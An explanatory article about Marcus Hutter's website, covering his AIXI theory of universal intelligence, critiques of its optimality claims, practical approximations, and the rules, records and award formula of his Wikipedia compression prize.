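# Marcus Hutter's website hutter1.net: AIXI, the compression prize and his views on superintelligence

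## What is hutter1.net, and what do people use it for?

hutter1.net is the personal website of Marcus Hutter, a researcher at Google DeepMind in London who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence. Around 2000 he devised AIXI, a definition of an ideal learning agent, and much of the site deals with that theory (he calls it Universal AI) and the mathematics under it. The rest holds his publications, his teaching material, advice for students, a prize for compressing Wikipedia that he pays for himself, and a fair amount of old material that he has never taken down.

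In *Research Projects of Marcus Hutter*, Hutter names two goals he has had since his youth, a physical theory of everything and artificial intelligence. He studied for both, taking physics up to a doctorate at LMU Munich and computer science at the Technical University of Munich. According to Springer's author note, he then worked for five years at a medical software company before his first research post in AI, which he started in 2000 at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland. He moved next to the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, and to DeepMind in 2019. *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* gives his present titles as Senior Staff Researcher at DeepMind and Honorary Professor at ANU. He tells applicants in *Available Jobs and Student Projects* that he can no longer hire anyone at the university.

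The site is a set of static pages in plain HTML, with navigation links at the top and bottom. It has no dated blog posts or comment threads. The home page lists news in one-line items, each starting with a year, from a 2017 web demonstration of AIXI to two books from 2026. One is a 14-author book on assessing AI consciousness, and the other is *Job-Less Utopia*, on economics after machines reach human-level general intelligence.

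### The ideas behind the pages

Most of the site assumes a few notions from computer science. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts, and the environment is whatever it acts on. Hutter (2005), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes the two as taking turns. The agent picks an action, such as moving a limb, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move. Reinforcement learning means learning from these rewards how to collect as much reward as possible over time. This is hard in general because the agent does not know at the start how its environment works. The theory begins with prediction because the agent has to predict what its actions will lead to.

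In *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, Hutter illustrates the link between compression and prediction with a run of 1,000 digits that begins 14159 and ends 01989. Someone who sees only noise can neither shorten the list nor guess the next digit, but a short program that generates the decimals of π does both for anyone who recognises them.

Kolmogorov complexity makes this exact. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. For a string x,

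K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x },

where U is some fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. The thousand digits of π have a low K for their length. So does a string of one million ones, the example that Hutter uses in *Marcus' Artificial Intelligence Page*. A string of coin flips almost always has a K close to its own length, since there is no shorter way to describe it than to spell it out. A counting argument shows that nearly all strings are like this. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁸ programs shorter than n − 8 bits, so under 0.4% of the strings can shrink by more than a byte. Real data compress only because they contain regularities.

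No procedure can compute K for every string. One can keep searching for shorter programs, but Hutter points out that even someone who had found the shortest one would not know it.

Solomonoff induction, named after the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff, uses simplicity to make predictions. It considers every program whose output agrees with the data so far and averages their predictions of what comes next. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. These starting weights are called the universal prior, a prior being what one believes before seeing data. Suppose the data are the first thousand digits of π, and a program that computes π takes 1,000 bits. A program that stores those digits and then continues arbitrarily needs more than 3,300 bits, because each decimal digit takes about 3.3. Its weight is smaller by a factor of more than 2²³⁰⁰, so the average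 puts nearly all its probability on the true next digit.

The method keeps every explanation that fits the data but favours simpler ones. According to Hutter, its predictions are optimal in expectation and with probability one, assuming only that the data come from some computable probability distribution. The method is as incomputable as K, so working programs can only approximate it. AIXI is roughly an agent that uses this predictor to choose the actions with the highest expected total reward.

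### What the site holds

The most useful page for researchers is probably the publication list, *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*. BibTeX is a format for references that scientists paste into their own papers. Many entries include the abstract and links to the paper, slides, a poster, a recording or code. The entry for *Language Modeling Is Compression*, a 2024 conference paper that Hutter wrote with eleven colleagues, links to the paper, slides and code, and gives the conference's acceptance rate (31%). Readers who want to know what a theorem says before working through its proof can often start with the talk.

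Hutter's two books on Universal AI each have a page. The page for the 2005 book has a long introduction, a one-line definition of AIXI, and nearly 400 slides with exercises, enough for at least 30 hours of lectures. Hutter taught versions of the course in Munich in 2003, in Helsinki in 2006, at ANU from 2010 to 2019 and in Zürich in 2012. One of the ANU versions has its own page, Hutter's *Advanced Topics in Artificial Intelligence COMP4620/COMP8620*, which lists about 25 hours of lectures and 50 hours of assignments. Hutter, Quarel and Catt wrote the second book, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for late undergraduates. They call it both a prequel and a sequel to the first because it teaches the background more gently and also covers the twenty years of work since.

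A separate page, *Algorithmic Information Theory*, covers the wider field of that name, which studies information in terms of program length. The page collects tutorials, books, papers and 30 hours of another lecturer's recordings, and lists more than seventy researchers with their specialities. There is also a moderated mailing list for people who work on Kolmogorov complexity and related subjects.

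The prize pages have different readers. Hutter pays people who beat the record for losslessly compressing a Wikipedia extract (so that the original can be restored exactly), and the records appear on his site. Slashdot drew on the site in 2023 for *Sixth 'Hutter Prize' Awarded for Achieving New Data Compression Milestone*, which reported a new record of 114,156,155 bytes. In *The Hutter Prize*, a January talk on the contest, Fraser (2026) sends the audience to the site for the results.

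Event organisers also use the short biography on the home page. AIML (2025), the Australian Institute for Machine Learning in Adelaide, reprinted it nearly word for word in a talk notice in November 2025, and the University of Cambridge did the same in February 2026. Both notices therefore say, without attributing the claim to Hutter, that his books develop "the first sound and complete theory of super-intelligent machines". This is Hutter's own assessment of his work, and its appearance on a university's page is not additional evidence for it.

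The site also serves as an archive. *Complete SiteMap of Marcus Hutter' HomePage* links to Hutter's papers in particle physics, including a 1996 doctoral thesis, and to worked exercises in quantum electrodynamics. It also lists private pages from before 2000 that he keeps "for nostalgic reasons". These show his pocket calculators from 1976 onwards, some of the first programs he wrote, Rubik's cubes, and holiday pictures from Australia and the United States. Another leftover, IDSIA's *One PhD Student Position Available*, advertises a doctoral post starting in April 2003 at roughly 35,000 Swiss francs a year. Hutter's hires that year included Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who came to do a PhD on AIXI.

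### Studying from the site

*Marcus' AI Recommendation Page* sets out a course of reading that would take most people years. It starts with Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, the standard survey, and Hutter wants students to program and solve at least some of its exercises. Next is Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, then Li and Vitányi's book on Kolmogorov complexity, which requires some background in the theory of computation. Hutter thinks students are ready for his own 2005 book only after these, with his 2024 book as the gentler companion. The course ends with one textbook each on machine learning and deep learning.

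Hutter divides AI into logic, planning and learning. He sets logic aside because, in humans, logical reasoning seems to grow out of the more basic abilities to learn and plan, so it may play no fundamental role in a general AI system. Learning and planning under uncertainty together make up reinforcement learning, but students of that field meet a bunch of methods whose connections are hard to see. Hutter thinks information theory supplies those connections, because generalisation and analogy both come down to the problem of induction, which the theory addresses directly. He acknowledges that his 2005 book offers "only a theory", and compares the gap between it and a practical agent to the gap between the theory of perfect play and a real chess program.

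Hutter puts deep learning so late in the list because he is recommending foundations, which he expects to outlast the field's fashions and funding slumps. He grants in the same passage that neural networks may be all that general intelligence requires. The order leads up to AIXI, and he says at the outset that he picked the books for their relevance to developing it. A newer note at the top narrows the audience further, to people who want to understand AI deeply or become research scientists working on general intelligence. According to the note, the many jobs created since DeepMind, OpenAI and ChatGPT call for other skills. Someone who wants to train language models for a living would do better to start near the end of the list.

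Hutter gives complete beginners a shorter reading list that starts with Sutton and Barto's textbook, since it needs no background. His list for school leavers runs from philosophy and logic through calculus, probability and C programming to automata theory, and includes the matching ANU course where one exists. He warns them that reading websites is no substitute for working through a textbook.

Hutter uses part of the earnings from his 2005 book to offer between 50 and 500 euros for solutions to some of its open problems. Problem 2.3, worth 100 euros, concerns a gap in the guarantee for Solomonoff induction. Success "with probability one" still allows failure on some exceptional sequences, including a few that pass every computable test of randomness. Hutter wants a universal predictor that succeeds on all the sequences that pass. The largest prize, 100 to 500 euros depending on progress,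 is for Problem 6.2, on how well AIXI does after a finite time rather than in the long run. He calls this one of the core open questions about AIXI.

Problem 2.9 is the only one he has marked as solved, with a reference to a 2011 paper. The problem is whether the predictor still learns the regular part of a sequence when only some of the bits, say every second one, follow a rule and the rest are arbitrary. Some of the other problems may also have been solved, since he updates the site so unevenly that the lack of a "solved" mark is weak evidence that a problem is open. He reserves the right to withdraw a reward if somebody has already published the solution.

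### How up to date it is

Hutter warns at the foot of the home page that several pages are "no longer maintained". The home page itself is still updated, and its news includes his books of 2026, but it is not a full record of what he does. For example, the news items omit his two-part lecture on Universal AI, listed for November 2025 in the programme of the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*.

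Some pages on the site are out of date, as the prize figures show. Hutter raised the fund from 50,000 to 500,000 euros in 2020. The main page, Hutter's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, lists the new sum and the records up to September 2024, when the record stood at about 110 megabytes. The site map and the AI overview page still list 50,000 euros. The prize FAQ has the right sum, but the record at the top is about 116 megabytes, which contestants have beaten four times since, even though answers further down mention a winner from 2023 and a book from 2024. Paragraphs on the same page can therefore be years apart in age. The latest event a passage mentions is usually the best clue to its date, since the "© 2000" at the bottom of the page doesn't help.

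The last entry in the publication list is a talk from November 2024, and nothing had been added by June 2026. Hutter kept publishing during that time. The bibliography service csauthors.net, on its page *Marcus Hutter*, lists at least 253 papers by him up to 2025, including *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* from May of that year. The research projects page mostly stops at 2010. The page for the 2024 book has only "TBA" under the heading "Introduction".

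Hutter has heard complaints about the look of the site and defends it in the prize FAQ. He prefers "function over form", dislikes modern pages that fill a large screen with a few words and empty space, and admits to enjoying the nostalgia. He also argues that HTML will be around forever, while website-building tools last a decade or two before something breaks, and he has no time or money to keep switching. A job advertisement from 2003 is still on the site, which supports his argument. The drawback is that when a fact changes, he has to correct it separately on every page that repeats it, and he did not update all the pages that mention the prize money.

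Some of the newer activity has moved off the site. In July 2025, Hutter announced a separate community website to the algorithmic information theory group (*AIT&ML Community Hub (live now) -and- Online&InPerson Symposium soon (30-31 July)*). It has a blog, and its organisers planned regular meetings and a reading group on the 2024 book. They also wanted to connect students with other senior researchers because more people apply to Hutter for supervision than he can take on, according to *Launching new AIXI research community website reading group*. The home page now links to that hub and to AIXI Labs, an organisation that uses AIXI to study the risks of superintelligent AI.

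## What is AIXI, and does it define the most intelligent agent?

AIXI is a rule for choosing actions in an unknown environment. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2000) gave "strong arguments" that it behaves optimally in any computable environment, and the page for his 2005 book describes it as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Part of that claim is true by definition, but the rest has not held up well, and Hutter himself produced some of the strongest results against it.

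### The formula from the inside out

On the book's page, Hutter writes the whole model in one line:

aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^−ℓ(q)

Here k is the current cycle and m is the last cycle of the agent's lifetime. The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, U is a universal computer, and q is a program that is ℓ(q) bits long.

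The innermost sum, on the right, runs over every program that would produce the observations and rewards of one complete history, past and future, in response to that history's actions. Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment and has the weight 2^−ℓ(q), as in the universal prior. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that contradict what has already happened. Noisy environments need no separate treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

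The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. To its left, the formula alternates between maximising over the agent's actions and averaging over what the environment might return. These steps are in chronological order because the agent picks each action after seeing the results of the earlier ones. Hutter compares this to minimax search in chess, where a program alternates between its own best move and the opponent's.

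A made-up example with two levers and two candidate programs shows the arithmetic. Under program q₁ (3 bits), lever A always gives a reward of 1 and lever B always gives 0. Under q₂ (4 bits), A always gives 0 and B always gives 1. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/16, which become 2/3 and 1/3 when scaled to add up to 1. With one pull left, the expected reward is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, so the agent pulls A. If more pulls remain and A gives 0, q₁ is ruled out, q₂ has all the weight, and the agent pulls B from then on.

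With two pulls left, the alternation matters because the agent can choose its second pull after seeing the first payoff. Suppose it starts with A. With probability 2/3, A pays, and the agent pulls A again and collects 2 in all. Otherwise it switches to B and collects 1. The expected total is 5/3, compared with 4/3 for either committing to A twice or starting with B. The formula contains no separate rule for exploring, because the expected total already includes the value of what the agent learns.

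Someone has to choose the sets of actions and percepts, the lifetime m, and the computer U before the formula yields an action. Hutter accepts any "reasonable" U, and much of the later difficulty comes from that word.

### Most intelligent by what measure?

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also turned this into a number:

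Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

Here π is a policy, a rule that maps each history to an action. The sum runs over all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, and V(π, μ) is the expected reward of π in μ, scaled to between 0 and 1.

AIXI gets the highest score by construction. A policy's weighted average reward over all environments equals its expected reward in the weighted mixture of them, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximizes that expected reward. In the lever example with two pulls, always pulling A scores 2/3 per pull, pulling at random scores 1/2, and AIXI scores 5/6, the highest score any policy can get. How much the top score means therefore depends on how good the measure is.

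Hutter also proved results that do not mention the measure. One is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this does not distinguish AIXI, because every policy is Pareto optimal across the computable environments, even one that does nothing. If a rival policy acts differently from the first after some history, there is a computable environment that replays that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as the first policy would and 0 forever if it does not. The rival does worse in that environment, so it cannot do at least as well as the first policy in all of them.

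Self-optimisation is a more informative property. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its expected reward converges to the best achievable in every environment in the class. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) recounts that Hutter proved in 2002 that if some policy is self-optimising for a class, AIXI is too. This result covers, for example, environments with a finite number of states where no mistake is permanent, provided the agent looks further and further ahead over time. It does not cover the class of all computable environments, because some contain traps. For example, if the first pull of A is fatal in one world and the first pull of B is fatal in another, no policy is safe in both.

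By 2009, Hutter was more cautious. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009), he concedes that "a convincing notion of optimality is still lacking". The book's page on his website refers to explaining and proving why AIXI "is the most intelligent general-purpose agent". The article has a version of the same passage that leaves out the mention of proof and adds "likely".

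### A prior that stops exploration

The lever example can also show what goes wrong with a bad choice of U. Suppose the first pull of A pays 0.1, which rules out both q₁ and q₂, and two other programs fit. Under q₃ (2 bits), A always pays 0.1, and the first pull of B permanently switches off both levers. Under q₄ (6 bits), A always pays 0.1 and B always pays 1. Their weights, 1/4 and 1/64, scale to 16/17 and 1/17. With n pulls left, staying with A is worth n/10 and moving to B is worth n/17, so the agent stays with A. Both programs predict the 0.1 from A, so their weights never change and the agent never tries B. If q₄ is true, the agent misses nine tenths of the available reward for the rest of its life.

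Leike and Hutter proved the general case. For any computable policy, they construct a universal prior, which they call "dogmatic", that makes AIXI follow it for as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a chosen threshold. The prior puts a large weight on an environment that looks normal until the agent deviates from the policy, and then gives zero reward forever. The construction is legitimate because a program's length depends on the computer that runs it, and on some universal computers the program for this environment is short.

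Pure prediction does not have this problem. Switching from one universal computer to another adds at most a constant number of errors to Solomonoff induction, because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. No such theorem holds for AIXI, which sees only the results of the actions it takes. An AIXI with one prior can score close to the minimum on the Legg-Hutter measure with another, and under some prior even an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory", and that every remaining optimality result for it was either trivial or dependent on the choice of U.

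There is no accepted test of naturalness that would exclude such a contrived computer, though Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural. Requiring U to be close to some reference computer doesn't solve the problem, because somebody would still have to choose the reference, and with a threshold of 1/1000, the dogmatic computer can run the original's programs with only 10 extra bits.

Another remedy is to force the agent to explore. BayesExp, a variant of AIXI devised by Tor Lattimore in 2013, does as well as possible in the long-run average, whatever the choice of U. To do so, it must take actions that it rates as probably very harmful or dangerous. The guarantee holds even if the agent enters a trap, because it can do no better from there. In the lever example, an agent that tries B loses everything if q₃ is true.

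*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Hutter and Legg, still places Universal AI at the end of the scale of machine intelligence and calls that endpoint "theoretically well understood". The mathematics is well understood, but the endpoint depends on the choice of U.

### Are simple worlds more likely?

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to weighting environments by simplicity. They welcome the Legg-Hutter idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but reject its appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. They argue that people disagree about what counts as simple, and they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Nature,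 they note, contains both elementary particles and galaxies.

The complaint about vagueness is only partly fair, since Kolmogorov complexity is exact once U is fixed, though the choice of U brings back some of the vagueness. The objection about likelihood is stronger. Hutter's page cites modern physics only as evidence that the world is computable, which is a weaker claim than that it is probably simple. Some preference of this kind is mathematically necessary, because weights on an infinite list of hypotheses can add up to 1 only if they shrink along the list, but this does not determine the order of the list.

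Dominitz and Manski would start by discarding any action if some alternative does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. They grant that there is no single best way to choose among the rest. Leike and Hutter's theorem on Pareto optimality means that this first step would discard no policies for an agent as general as AIXI. Such an agent therefore needs a prior, some other criterion, or a much narrower list of possible worlds. Occam's razor is one candidate, but its defenders still have to explain why it should be chosen over the others.

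### An agent outside its world

AIXI's own computation is not part of any environment it considers. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the simulation. A real machine is part of the physical world, where events can alter its program.

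The most direct repair has the predictor treat actions and percepts as one sequence governed by the same laws. Researchers had generally assumed that this version, which Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI, would fail, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter tested it on an environment where the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit as its reward. Using the 2011 paper that solved Hutter's Problem 2.9, they proved that for some sequences of actions the joint predictor never learns that the reward copies the action. The predictor in ordinary AIXI does learn this.

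Rescaling the joint predictor's probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes the problem in every deterministic environment. Whether it does so in noisy environments is an open question. The failure also depends on an adversary choosing the actions. Joint AIXI might never choose those actions itself, so the proof does not show that it would fail in practice.

Another difficulty is that AIXI's list of possible environments leaves out any world containing a second AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment on the list. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, avoid this problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that programs can query about other programs, including ones that also use the oracle. They use it to define a class of strategies that contains all the computable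 ones and the best responses to beliefs about that class, so agents from the class can model one another consistently. Some of these agents provably converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player gains much by changing strategy alone, even if the rules of the game are unknown to them at the start. A real program can approximate the oracle ever more closely, but there is no way to tell how close it is at any stage. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the approach, but point out that it still assumes unlimited computation, which leaves its treatment of self-improvement unclear.

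*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter co-wrote, goes further and changes how the agent decides. The agent predicts whole universes that include itself, so it treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. The standard illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. Each copy gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent defects if it treats its choice as independent of its copy's choice. The embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates and ends up with more. The simplicity prior encourages this reasoning because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents.

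The Legg-Hutter measure cannot capture this advantage because its environments respond only to an agent's actions, not to the program it runs. The measure therefore excludes any world that contains a copy of whichever agent is being tested. AIXI ranks first only among agents that exist outside their environment.

### Attempts to build it

No computer can evaluate the formula, since it sums over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Hutter calls this AIXI's major drawback in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) and answers it with AIXItl, a computable version that does at least as well as any other agent limited to t steps of computation and programs of l bits. Its running time is of the order of t·2^l. There are about 2^l programs of that length, and for l = 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, that is roughly 10³⁰. A machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need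 some 40,000 years to give each of them a single step. Hutter says the factor can be reduced in various ways, but AIXItl remains a theoretical construction. Bad priors affect it too. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a "Gödel prior" that keeps AIXItl from taking any action.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes the first version of AIXI that an ordinary computer could run. This version replaces the sum over programs with context tree weighting, a fast way of averaging over many predictors that each look back a limited number of bits. It also replaces the full search through possible futures with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some of them. According to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), the agent learned to play TicTacToe, Pacman and Kuhn Poker (a much simplified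 form of poker) by trial and error, without being told the rules. This showed that the theory could lead to a working program. However, the games are small, and a predictor that recognises only patterns in recent bits is no longer universal.

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) extends the method by letting a designer supply background knowledge as logical statements. This makes it more practical, but AIXI was originally attractive because it needed no such knowledge. The 2024 textbook by Hutter and colleagues explains context tree weighting and Monte Carlo tree search with pseudo-code, experimental results for comparison, and links to Java and C programs.

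Later work addresses the planning. Elliot Catt, a co-author of that textbook, and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that this agent predicts its own future behaviour instead of searching through every possible course of action. It then picks the action with the highest predicted value. Kim and Lee report that the original proof of Self-AIXI's optimality rested on unjustified assumptions. They repair the proof by making the agent act at random a small fraction of the time. The oracle construction of Wyeth and colleagues gives the agent consistent beliefs about its own policy, which had also been missing.

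Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, directly predicts the total reward that will follow each action, without the model of the environment that every earlier universal agent had. They prove that it eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best result still achievable, provided that its hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards. For a margin of 0.1, with each reward counting 1% less per step of delay, their theorem permits at most one random action in 10,000. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, and the best result still achievable may be poor if the agent has already made an irreversible mistake. AIQI also lacks AIXI's self-optimising property, but it is the kind of competitor that Hutter said in 2009 AIXI lacked.

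Neural networks can replace the predictor and need less computation. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) generated training data by running programs on universal computers and trained networks to predict the output. It found that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from such data. A trained network then imitates Solomonoff induction without searching through programs for each prediction.

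No network imitates Solomonoff induction perfectly, and Li and Teng (2026) calculated in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* how much prediction error this adds. If a network's expected loss is η bits above the ideal, the extra error averaged over environments by their prior weights is only of the order of η. In a single environment of complexity K, it can reach the order of η·2^K, and infinitely many environments allow errors of this order. With η = 0.01 and ignoring constant factors, that is about 10 when K is 10 bits and about 10 million when K is 30 bits. A network can therefore do very well on average and still fail badly in a rare, complex environment.

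*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) describes a further risk of planning with such a network. Training constrains the network's predictions only for actions that occur in the data. If nobody in the training records ever pulled lever B, the network can predict anything for B without increasing its loss. A planner looks for actions with high predicted reward, so it tends to choose those whose reward the network overestimates. Suwandi proves that the possible error grows to the order of κ·η·2^K, where κ is the largest ratio between how often the agent encounters a situation and how often that situation occurs in the training data. If the agent encounters a situation that never occurs in the data, κ is infinite, but Suwandi can still bound the lost reward using the probability that the agent enters situations the data cover poorly.

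## Why does Hutter pay people to compress Wikipedia?

Hutter pays people to compress Wikipedia because a good compressor has to be a good predictor, and AIXI chooses its actions by predicting their consequences. Compression also gives the contest an objective score. Hutter writes on the prize page that while "intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers". He also presents better compressors there as a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level.

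### From prediction to a short file

Hutter gives the full argument in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* FAQ. If a model M assigns the data X a probability P(X | M), arithmetic coding can store X in about log₂(1/P(X | M)) bits. A letter to which the model assigns probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one to which it assigns probability 1/1,024 takes 10.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) shows how arithmetic coding works on the word AIXI. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible letters in proportion to their predicted probabilities. A has probability 0.45, so it gets the interval from 0 to 0.45. The coder then divides that interval for the next letter, and the letter I, with probability 0.6, gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. After four letters, the coder stores a number inside the final interval using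 seven bits, 0101010, where plain text would take 32. The decoder uses the same model to make the same divisions, and at each step it picks the letter whose interval contains the number. The higher the probabilities the model gave to the actual letters, the wider the final interval and the fewer bits needed to specify a number inside it.

The decoder needs the model too, so the total length is L(M) + log₂(1/P(X | M)), where L(M) is the length of the model. A model that gives this exact text probability 1 makes the second term zero, but it has to contain the whole text. A model that treats all texts as equally likely is tiny but doesn't compress the text. A rule of grammar is worth including if it saves more bits than it adds to the model. According to Hutter, the model with the smallest total also gives the best predictions of future data.

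The link between compression and prediction is mathematically proven, but the link between prediction and good action is weaker, because a fixed encyclopedia contains nothing about the results of an agent's own actions. Slashdot's launch announcement, *Compress Wikipedia and Win AI Prize*, simplified the theory. It described an agent that uses only the smallest program that fits its observations, whereas AIXI averages over all programs that fit.

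Hutter argues that understanding a text makes the compressed file shorter. His example is a sentence about HTML and XML, two languages for marking up documents, with twelve words blanked out. Someone who knows no English can still see that "HTML and XML documents" appears near the start, so the two blanks before "documents" at the end are probably the same two names. A reader of English with some grasp of counting can also work out that the blank before "types" is "two", because a list of two things follows. Someone who follows the subject will guess "reference" and then "references", but it probably takes a specialist to supply "attribute values". Good guesses save bits, so if a pattern matcher gives "two" a probability of 1/1,000 and a reader gives it 1/2, the reader's version is about nine bits shorter.

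The example shows that understanding helps, but a smaller file isn't proof of more understanding. About a quarter of the contest's text consists of tables, links and other markup, and a program can produce a smaller file by handling those better. Matt Mahoney, a member of the prize committee, argued in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006) that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. His argument is about ideal compression, while contestants typically improve on each other by one or two percent.

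### The rules and the reasons for them

Contestants compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia as it stood on 3 March 2006. In a standard entry, they submit a compressor and the self-extracting archive it produces, and Hutter adds their sizes.

The archive must reproduce the file exactly, typos included. Although people remember a text's content and forget its misprints, Hutter argues that nobody knows in advance what is noise. For example, some keyboards swap y and z, so typos with those letters may be more common in articles on certain subjects, and a program that finds such a pattern has learned something about the world. Anyone with a lossy compressor can still enter by attaching a list of corrections.

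Program size counts because a contestant could otherwise submit a one-gigabyte decompressor that prints Wikipedia from an empty archive. Hutter counts the compressor's size too, so that nobody can work out the compression beforehand, by hand or on a supercomputer, and submit a "compressor" that only outputs the result. The size rule also replaces the usual split between training data and a hidden test. A huge network trained on the whole internet may have had the test text in its training data, but under Hutter's scoring whatever it has memorised counts towards its size.

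The hardware limits are 10GB of memory, 100GB of temporary disk space and no GPU, the type of chip that runs most modern AI. The site gives conflicting time limits of 50 hours in the prize table and 100 in the FAQ. The current Hutter Prize rules use a formula, 70,000/T hours, where T is the machine's score on the speed test Geekbench 5. The two test machines score 1,427 and 1,310 on one core, which gives 49 and 53 hours. The FAQ restricts entries to a single core, but the rules also list the machines' multi-core scores, which would give a much shorter limit.

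Hutter wants people with ordinary computers to be able to compete. The first winner, Alexander Rhatushnyak, had to cycle 8 kilometres to a friend's house to test his code. Hutter calculated that 5,000 contestants spending 100 euros each on extra memory would together spend as much as the whole prize fund. He excludes GPUs because they favour algorithms that do many similar calculations at once. He gives the example of sparse neural networks, which leave out most connections and did poorly on GPUs until the hardware supported them.

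Winners must publish documented source code under an open-source licence. Before the 2020 relaunch, this was not required, and Rhatushnyak, who won all four earlier awards, kept his code private, so other contestants could not build on it. Since the change, four awards have gone to four different people, and the recent winners have built on one another's programs.

### Records and awards

The prize began in 2006 with a fund of 50,000 euros and a smaller file, enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of the same snapshot. Hutter chose it because people could still download it by modem and because many compressors crashed on the full gigabyte. The committee predicted improvements of 3% a year in the Hutter Prize's *Pledge Agreement*, a form for additional donors. Rhatushnyak won four awards, worth 8,847 euros in total, for reducing the compressed file from 18,324,887 bytes to 15,284,944 by November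 2017. This was about half the predicted rate of improvement.

In February 2020, Hutter multiplied the file size, the prize money and the limits on time, memory and disk space by ten. *Hutter Prize Goes Big* (Bowery, 2020) announced the new contest and described its file, enwik9, as roughly what a person can read in a lifetime. Nobody beat the starting record for almost a year, so from January 2021 Hutter eased the target by 5,000 bytes a day until somebody won.

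| Date | Winner | Program | Total bytes | Improvement | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | phda9 | 116,673,681 | starting record | none |
| May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | starlit | 115,352,938 | 1.1% | €9,000 |
| July 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | fast cmix | 114,156,155 | 1.04% | €5,187 |
| February 2024 | Kaido Orav | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 1.38% | €6,911 |
| September 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 1.59% | €7,950 |

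Hutter's table listed no later record in April 2026. The next winner needs a total below 109,685,197 bytes.

An award equals the fund times the fractional improvement, Z × (L − S)/L, where Z is the 500,000 euros, L the old record and S the new one. Orav's entry of February 2024 saved 1,577,833 of 114,156,155 bytes, or 1.38%, which earned 6,911 euros. The smallest award is 1% of the fund, or 5,000 euros. Margaritov received more than the formula gives for his 1.13% improvement because of the daily easing. At Hutter's rate of about 21.73 euros a day, 150 days add 3,260 euros to the basic 5,660, for a total of about 8,920. This is close to the 9,000 in the table, but the FAQ puts the award at 8,260.

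The fund does not shrink after a payment, and nobody can win all of it at once. Halving the record would earn 250,000 euros. Hutter calculates that total payments would reach 500,000 euros only if contestants got the file down to 43 megabytes in steps of 1%. So far, the eight awards in his tables add up to 37,895 euros. The prize page's total of 29,945 euros leaves out the latest award. Under the rules, winners cannot legally enforce payment.

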